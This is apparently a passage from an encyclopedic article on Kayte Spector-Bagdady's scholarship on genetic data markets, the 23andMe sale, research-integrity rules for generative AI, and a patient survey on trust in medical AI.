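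Suppose a geneticist needs 20,000 people for a study of kidney disease, and no database she can use has that many people of African ancestry. She won't list ancestry among her criteria for a database because she doesn't expect to find that data, but if someone asks whether she would like it, she says yes.

The interviews support this explanation. When pressed about diversity, almost all of the same 23 people agreed that it was important, and most said they had little opportunity to consider it. But her claim that researchers "overwhelmingly" say yes when asked directly is too strong for at least one group. Of the 210 survey respondents who had never used data from Indigenous people, 121 said they were interested in doing so, which committed them to nothing, and 89 said they were not.

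The supply of data is a large part of the problem. People of European ancestry were the only group for which most users found enough data, regardless of who ran the database. The researchers found no significant difference on this point between government, consortium and private databases, but only 52 people rated the European samples in private databases, too few to detect a modest difference. Of the 211 respondents who wanted to study a new group, 201 said that more diversity in existing databases would help, and 166 wanted better access to databases that were already diverse.

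All of Us, the federal program that recruited mostly from underrepresented groups, helps less than it could because its data are kept separate from the larger databases and its more detailed consent process makes them harder to combine with other data. Spector-Bagdady thinks this consent process probably helped the program recruit people.

Some scholars have proposed funding more scientists from minority groups because they expect these scientists to do more research with minority populations. Jaffe and colleagues found no association between researchers' race, gender or seniority and the ancestries they had studied. Spector-Bagdady interprets this as a sign that researchers' choice of data depends more on the structure of academic careers than on their preferences. However, only four of the 294 respondents were Black, 12 were Hispanic and none were Indigenous, so the survey could have missed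 even a large difference by race. Spector-Bagdady says there are other good reasons to fund scientists from minority groups.

### The argument of "The Genetic Data Market"

In the 2025 article, Spector-Bagdady uses these findings to argue what universities should do now that the federal government is cutting their research funding. She begins by arguing that universities and companies do not have to gain at each other's expense. NIH funding contributed to 99.4% of the drugs the FDA approved between 2010 and 2019. That funding totaled $187 billion, about as much as industry invested.

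Her 2021 argument was based on the bargaining power that universities drew from federal money, and that power is now shrinking. By her 2025 account, the Trump administration had canceled about $11 billion in research grants. Universities are also losing control of medical records as companies collect health data through apps and buy clinics. UnitedHealth, an insurance and health care company, acquired stakes in more than 100 outpatient surgical centers in one year.

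Universities are weakest in computing. Michigan reported access to 300 graphics processors, the chips used for machine learning, while OpenAI had 16,000 at one site in Texas. By then, Michigan had joined an OpenAI program that offers universities research money and computing time. Academics who need a company's computers as well as its data are in a weak position to demand better terms.

She argues that universities still have their expertise. Her main example is 23andMe, which collects health information through customer surveys. Regulators were at first skeptical of such data, and drug companies need data that regulators will accept. Academics help show that the data are sound by publishing studies based on them in leading journals, and one interviewee thought this might help 23andMe sell to drug developers. In 2015, the biotech company Genentech agreed to a $60 million deal for drug research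 using 23andMe's data on Parkinson's disease.

Individual researchers ask for too little in return for this expertise. They need papers and grants, and according to the survey, they focus more on getting the data than on what happens afterward. She therefore wants universities to act together and require any company that wants to work with academics to follow institutional policies ensuring that the research applies to, or is aimed at, communities that research has historically left out.

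Her precedent dates from the 2000s, when Yale, Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Davis banned drug sales representatives from campus in quick succession. Many other hospitals followed. A later study found that doctors at these centers prescribed less of the drugs the representatives had promoted and more of other drugs, often cheaper generics.

The part about individual researchers is the best supported, because it rests on both the interviews and the survey. The precedent of hospitals banning sales representatives is weaker. A hospital that bans them gives up free lunches and some product information, and it can act alone. A university that turns down a data partnership may lose a study, a grant or access to computers, and the company can take its offer to a university with looser rules. The early bans spread because each hospital gave up little.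 The first university to set conditions on partnerships would give up more, which is a good reason for universities to act together but would also make it difficult for them to do so.

A company can also hire experts away from a university. The university's policy applies only to those who stay, and strict rules could give some a reason to leave. A company may also need academic approval less once its data have a good reputation.

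The survey results both support and weaken her case. If geneticists are already moving to government databases, universities can do without a private one, at least while the government keeps funding its own. But private databases are no more diverse than the others, so a company could not meet a condition about underrepresented communities just by opening its files. Someone would have to recruit new participants, which takes years and money, and the article does not settle who would pay. Spector-Bagdady leaves the content of the policies to other work. Michigan's release committee shows that one university can impose conditions on companies, but it does not show that many universities could hold to the same conditions.

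She considers the alternatives worse. She thinks that new privacy legislation is unlikely to be effective under the current administration, that NIH has less influence because it has less money, and that companies have failed for years to regulate themselves. It is easier to believe that her proposal is the best option left than that it is likely to succeed.

### The sale of 23andMe

23andMe, the company at the center of Spector-Bagdady's argument, changed owners while she was making it. It had been privately owned and then publicly traded, and by September 2025 it belonged to a nonprofit called TTAM. The company had more than 15 million customers, most of whom had agreed to let it use their data for research. It also reported agreements to share data with major universities and over 150 drug and biotech companies.

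In her public comments on the sale, Spector-Bagdady pointed out that 23andMe held more than genetic data. Her University of Michigan profile links to the comments under the headline "23andMe is potentially selling more than just genetic data". Customers had also given the company over 4 billion answers about their diagnoses, medications and side effects, diet and family history. A customer may remember that the company has her DNA but forget that she also told it about her depression or her mother's cancer. A buyer can understand those answers without knowing genetics, and they are worth more to a drug company when they come with DNA.

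HIPAA does not ordinarily protect answers given to a testing company. Earlier in 2025, Spector-Bagdady and the legal scholar Anya Prince had written in *JAMA* about protecting privacy when genetic databases are commercialized. The sale of 23andMe also confirmed a concern from her 2020 talk, that researchers who depend on a company's database depend on whoever owns the company next. Customers also depend on the new owner, and they had no say in choosing it.

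## Work on medical AI and data privacy, 2023–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, Epic, the largest supplier of electronic medical records to US acute care hospitals, was testing OpenAI's GPT-4 at three health systems, and Spector-Bagdady had begun to write about how such models would affect research. *Generative-AI-Generated Challenges for Health Data Research* (Spector-Bagdady, 2023) described four ways that generative AI, which produces new text, images or data on request, differs from earlier AI for people who work with health data.

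Earlier tools required programming skill, which limited who could use them. A generative model takes requests in plain language and returns fluent, agreeable answers, so many more researchers can use it, including many who will use it badly. Some of its output is false or copied, and that output may lack the signs scientists use to recognize untrustworthy human work. Developers had also not documented their training data, which makes it hard to check for bias. The little they had disclosed was concerning, because OpenAI had trained GPT-2, an earlier model, partly on pages linked from Reddit, whose American users were mostly men aged 18 to 29. She also noted that universities and funders punish researchers for deliberate or reckless misconduct, and nobody had worked out how that standard applies to errors produced by software.

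### Privacy principles and the Michigan committee

In *Translating Commercial Health Data Privacy Ethics into Change* (2023), Spector-Bagdady and Nicholson Price, her co-author on shadow health records, asked why decades of ethical writing about health data had changed so little in business. They were responding to McCoy and colleagues, who wanted companies to minimize harm, share benefits and burdens fairly, and respect people's choices. Spector-Bagdady and Price did not dispute these principles, but they thought companies had little reason to follow them.

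One reason is that privacy protections do not attract customers. In surveys, 81% of Americans say the risks of commercial data sharing outweigh the benefits. But only about one consumer in 1,000 opens a website's terms of service, or one in 10,000 if doing so takes two clicks, and the median reading time for a policy is 29 seconds. Giving people finer control over their data makes them more likely to share it, and developers know this. Fear of future regulation has not restrained companies much either. Google published principles for ethical AI and then, in Spector-Bagdady and Price's account, fired both leaders of its ethical AI team.

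Spector-Bagdady and Price still support a comprehensive privacy law, but since none has passed, they suggest mandatory disclosure of companies' privacy practices, lawsuits, and the collective bargaining by academic medical centers that Spector-Bagdady had proposed in 2021. Much evidence shows that people don't read privacy disclosures, so requiring them makes more sense if the readers are regulators and auditors, who can compare a company's promises with its conduct. Spector-Bagdady and Price do mention enforcement as a benefit. Lawsuits look less promising. The patient who sued the University of Chicago and Google lost, and Spector-Bagdady and Price see only limited hope for plaintiffs who can show that an invasion of privacy cost them money.

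In May 2023 the University of Michigan's provost and chief information officer set up an 18-member committee on generative AI, on which Spector-Bagdady represented the medical school. Its preliminary report was due by June 30, according to the university's *Committee to explore applications of generative AI*. The members recommended standards for privacy, data use and research integrity, and secure access to AI tools for the whole university, according to The University Record's *Advisory report begins integration of generative AI at U-M*. In the university's *U-M Artificial Intelligence Committee Reports*, the sponsors called the report "by no means comprehensive" and acknowledged that some areas were underdeveloped.

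She has since served on the continuing generative AI committee for the campus and Michigan Medicine. In an account for the University of Michigan, she said she had also given input on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### When the software makes the error

US rules define research misconduct as fabrication (making up data), falsification (altering it) or plagiarism (using other people's work without credit). Suppose a researcher asks a model to summarize 40 patient interviews and tabulate the results. The model might add a remark that no patient made, change a figure while reformatting the table, and describe the findings in sentences copied from another team's article. If she publishes the result unchecked, the paper will contain fabricated, falsified and plagiarized material, and she may not know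 it. OpenAI's transcription tool Whisper has made similar errors in clinics, inserting invented passages, including nonexistent treatments, into records of conversations between doctors and patients.

The federal rules exclude honest error from misconduct. Officials must show that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly and departed significantly from the accepted practices of the field. In *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* (2025), Spector-Bagdady used two older cases to show the effect of this requirement.

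In 1986 Thereza Imanishi-Kari, David Baltimore and colleagues published an immunology paper in the journal *Cell*. Margot O'Toole, a junior scientist in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, challenged the data, and investigators found records scattered around the laboratory in no order. The researchers retracted the paper in 1991 but were eventually cleared of misconduct because they had not intended to deceive. Clearing them did not help O'Toole, who had spent a year trying to replicate the work, or researchers elsewhere who had built on it. In 2018 a judge was stricter with a scientist named Kreipke, finding that he had been reckless to assume the material in his grants and articles was reliable when he knew his laboratory kept poor records.

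Spector-Bagdady contrasts these cases with two other parts of medicine. A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show an injury, but a researcher who skips a required step in human subjects research, such as consent, has broken the rules even if nobody gets hurt. For research integrity, the government acts only after wrongdoing occurs, and then it considers intent.

She gives two reasons not to wait any longer. Accidental misconduct will become more common, because AI models copy text and generate false data. Deliberate misconduct will be harder to prove, because people can now fabricate a convincing dataset in minutes. In one test, researchers told GPT-4 to fabricate a clinical dataset in which one eye operation outperformed another, and the result looked authentic to experts. Research fraud also happens without AI. In 2020 two leading journals published COVID-19 drug studies based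 on fabricated data, supposedly from 671 hospitals, and the World Health Organization paused clinical trials in response. Other scientists exposed that fraud by asking to see the data, a check that a good enough fake dataset would pass.

She proposes turning accepted practices into requirements that apply in advance. If the accepted practice is to disclose that AI helped make a figure, a researcher who does not disclose it has broken a rule, and nobody has to prove that the figure is false. The revised federal rules, in force since January 2026, allow for this because they define accepted practices as the "commonly accepted professional codes or norms" of the researchers and institutions that the Public Health Service funds. If a profession agreed on norms for AI, officials could enforce them.

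The same revision weakens her case a little. It defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk, and researchers now generally know that models generate false material. A researcher who publishes a model's output unchecked may already be reckless in the way Kreipke was, although officials would still have to find the error. Her rule would help most with careless researchers, who would check more if they had to account for their methods. It would do less against forgers, who will not disclose their forgery, and she acknowledges that undeclared use of AI in publications is already widespread. She told Michigan Medicine that she uses AI herself to understand the literature on a topic. When most researchers do so, readers will learn very little from a statement that a paper involved AI. A requirement to check the output against the original records would protect them better.

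Her view of whether generative AI can act with intent changed between the two articles. In 2023 she wrote that it can make up data "intentionally". By 2025 she wrote that it cannot act with intentionality at all. Her argument depends on the later view, because a rule that requires intent does not apply if the researcher did not mean to mislead anyone and the software could not intend to.

### What telling patients can achieve

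Spector-Bagdady also addressed disclosure in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (2025), an editorial on AI in patient care written with Alex John London. Informed consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible; surgery, for example, would be assault without it. Spector-Bagdady and London warn against expecting consent to do the same for a poor AI tool. Consent serves autonomy, the patient's right to choose according to her own values. A tool's safety and its equal performance across patient groups are matters of beneficence (the duty to do good) and justice, which a patient cannot judge for herself or fix by signing a form.

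They compare two tools. One is a chatbot that screens people for depression before they book a therapy appointment. People who would rather not discuss their mood with software can decline, so they have a real choice. The other is an alert in the medical record that warns staff when a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients and doctors usually can't opt out of the alert, just as patients can't choose how the hospital sterilizes its operating rooms. Mentioning the alert on an admission form doesn't give patients a choice, because they must accept the form to get care.

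The hospital must have good evidence that both tools are safe, effective and fair before it makes sense to sort the uses that need consent from those that are part of running a hospital. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen had observed that a doctor's legal duty to disclose the use of AI is probably strongest when the doctor has no good reason to believe its recommendation. Spector-Bagdady and London accept this as law, since any reasonable patient would want to know. But a doctor with credible reason to think a tool is faulty should not use it, even if the patient agrees.

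Their argument is persuasive about tools known to be bad. It is less helpful for a tool with only thin evidence, which is common for new technology, because they do not say how much evidence is enough. Medicine already offers unproven treatments to willing patients through research under IRB review, and their argument suggests treating an unproven AI tool the same way. The argument also leaves room for telling patients about the sepsis alert. They leave the best practice for disclosure open, and a hospital might reasonably tell patients about AI out of honesty, as Spector-Bagdady had wanted hospitals to do about commercial use of specimens.

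### The patient survey

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, including Price, asked 3,000 US adults what they would want to hear about AI used in their care. The survey, reported in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ran from December 11, 2024 to January 1, 2025. The researchers were especially interested in the "human in the loop", a clinician who checks an AI system's output and can change or reject it.

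Each respondent imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth at a medical facility photographed the rash and an AI model gave an initial diagnosis. Respondents then saw two versions of the visit, said which they would prefer and why, and rated their trust in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. They did this six times, which produced 36,000 rated visits. All the visits used AI and cost the same, but they differed in six features. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each one changed the probability of someone choosing a visit, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

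| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect on choice, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 (31.0 to 33.9) |
| AI about equal to a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 (23.4 to 26.2) |
| AI about equal to a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 (17.7 to 20.5) |
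| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 (17.3 to 19.5) |
| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | 11.9 (10.6 to 13.1) |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 (10.1 to 12.1) |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 (10.1 to 12.1) |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | 7.8 (6.8 to 8.8) |
| AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy data | No information about the data | No detectable effect |

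Respondents had to pick one visit from each pair, so they chose the average visit half the time. An effect of 18.4 points means that they chose visits with a clinician about 59% of the time and visits without one about 41%. Trust ratings followed much the same pattern as choices. Women trusted the AI visits less than men did overall, but the same features influenced both.

The strangest result is that people liked representative data, yet viewed an AI trained mostly on data from wealthy white men no less favorably than one they knew nothing about. They may assume the worst when told nothing, or perhaps many did not see why the makeup of the data would affect a diagnosis. In either case, a hospital that disclosed such bias could not count on patients to avoid the tool, which supports Spector-Bagdady and London's view that patients cannot be the safeguard.

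In one pair of visits from the survey, the first uses an AI that is better than a specialist. A clinician is present and the local hospital has certified the system, but its training data come disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people, and it has no FDA approval. The second uses an AI that is about as good as a general practitioner and has FDA approval, but there is no clinician, no local certification and no information about the training data. The Mayo Clinic has certified neither system. The points in the table add up to 58.7 for the first visit and 30.2 for the second, but the 28.5-point difference does not necessarily predict the margin by which the first would win.

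The averages cannot simply be added together, because the value of one feature may depend on the others. For example, a clinician might add 30 points when the AI is no better than a general practitioner but only 7 when it matches or beats a specialist. The average would be about 18, so a sum that used it would greatly overstate what the clinician adds in the second case. Bracic and colleagues warn that the results offer no insight into particular combinations of features. The results do not show, for instance, how much FDA approval is worth to a patient who already knows that the Mayo Clinic has certified the system.

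The university's publicity presented a doctor's presence as a condition for patients to accept AI. Wadley reported the study under the headline *The algorithm will see you now? Patients say not without a doctor nearby*, and the University of Michigan ran the same story under a friendlier one, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*. The survey cannot support either headline, because respondents had no option to turn down AI and they chose visits without a clinician two times in five. The story itself reports that accuracy outweighed every other feature.

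Still, the headlines have some basis. Accuracy comes first in the table partly because the comparison is with an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would want to buy. If the AI already matches a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds 13.4 points to acceptance, while adding a clinician adds 18.4. A hospital with a decent system may therefore increase acceptance more by involving a doctor than by improving the model.

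The survey asked only about a clinician being "present", so respondents may have pictured someone checking the diagnosis or just a person to talk to. Price told Wadley that hospitals should not assume clinicians will have the training, time or skill to oversee AI in each visit, or that they will be available at all. AI could do the most good in places with few doctors, and a strong preference for having one in the room would limit its use there.

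Local certification had the smallest positive effect, although only a local check shows whether a system works in a particular hospital. Bracic and colleagues take this small effect as a reason to invest more in local checks, but a hospital that simply followed patients' preferences would buy the Mayo Clinic's approval and skip its own testing. Safety, which the survey did not measure, is a better reason to invest in local checks.

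The survey asked English speakers with internet access to imagine a visit for one moderate-risk complaint, and they might behave differently in a real one. People worried about cancer might care more about the clinician, or more about accuracy. The survey also gave respondents facts that hospitals rarely tell patients, and asked them to assume those facts were true. It is therefore better evidence of what well-informed patients would weigh than of how patients choose now.

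### AI's promise, bias and identifiability

In a 2026 interview with Michigan Medicine, Spector-Bagdady said she expects AI to analyze millions of genetic variants together with people's habits, diagnoses and medicines, faster and more thoroughly than older methods. But she called this "still a promise" and said there were few concrete cases of AI making people's lives better. Her survey article describes one such case, an FDA-cleared tool that lets a technician diagnose diabetic eye disease without a specialist, which helps patients who have trouble seeing one.

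She also warned against assuming that AI is neutral. Her example was a system that predicted which patients needed extra help managing their care and recommended white patients more often than Black patients. By her account, the system treated return visits to the hospital as a sign of need, when they were partly a sign of access to care. To fix this, someone had to notice that the system was predicting who would get care rather than who needed it, since adding more Black patients to the data would not have changed that.

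She drew a much broader conclusion, that all AI does is "replicate the world". That is wrong as a general claim. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical theorems that nobody had proved before, so they could not have copied the proofs. Her warning about bias does not depend on the broader claim. A proof can be checked step by step however the system arrived at it, but a prediction about a patient relies on records that may be misleading from the start, so a system capable of original mathematics can still repeat a hospital's old inequalities.

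The interviewer asked whether it was paranoid to think that AI could trace her de-identified genetic data back to her, and Spector-Bagdady replied that everybody in the field was debating the question. Raw DNA does not come with a name, so identifying its owner requires other information, but a long enough stretch of it can belong to only one person. Lawyers have argued for almost 20 years about which of these facts should determine whether genetic data count as identifiable. Some laws now treat the data as always identifiable, while others do not.

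On July 31, 2026, she posted a preprint with J. Seeman, S. Marcus and D. Maust, which the University of Michigan lists as *Identifying "Identifiability:" From Regulatory Illusions to Techno-normative Frameworks to Protect Health Data Privacy*. She also told Michigan Medicine that the university had just updated its clinical consent form so that people get the same information about their data whichever law applies.
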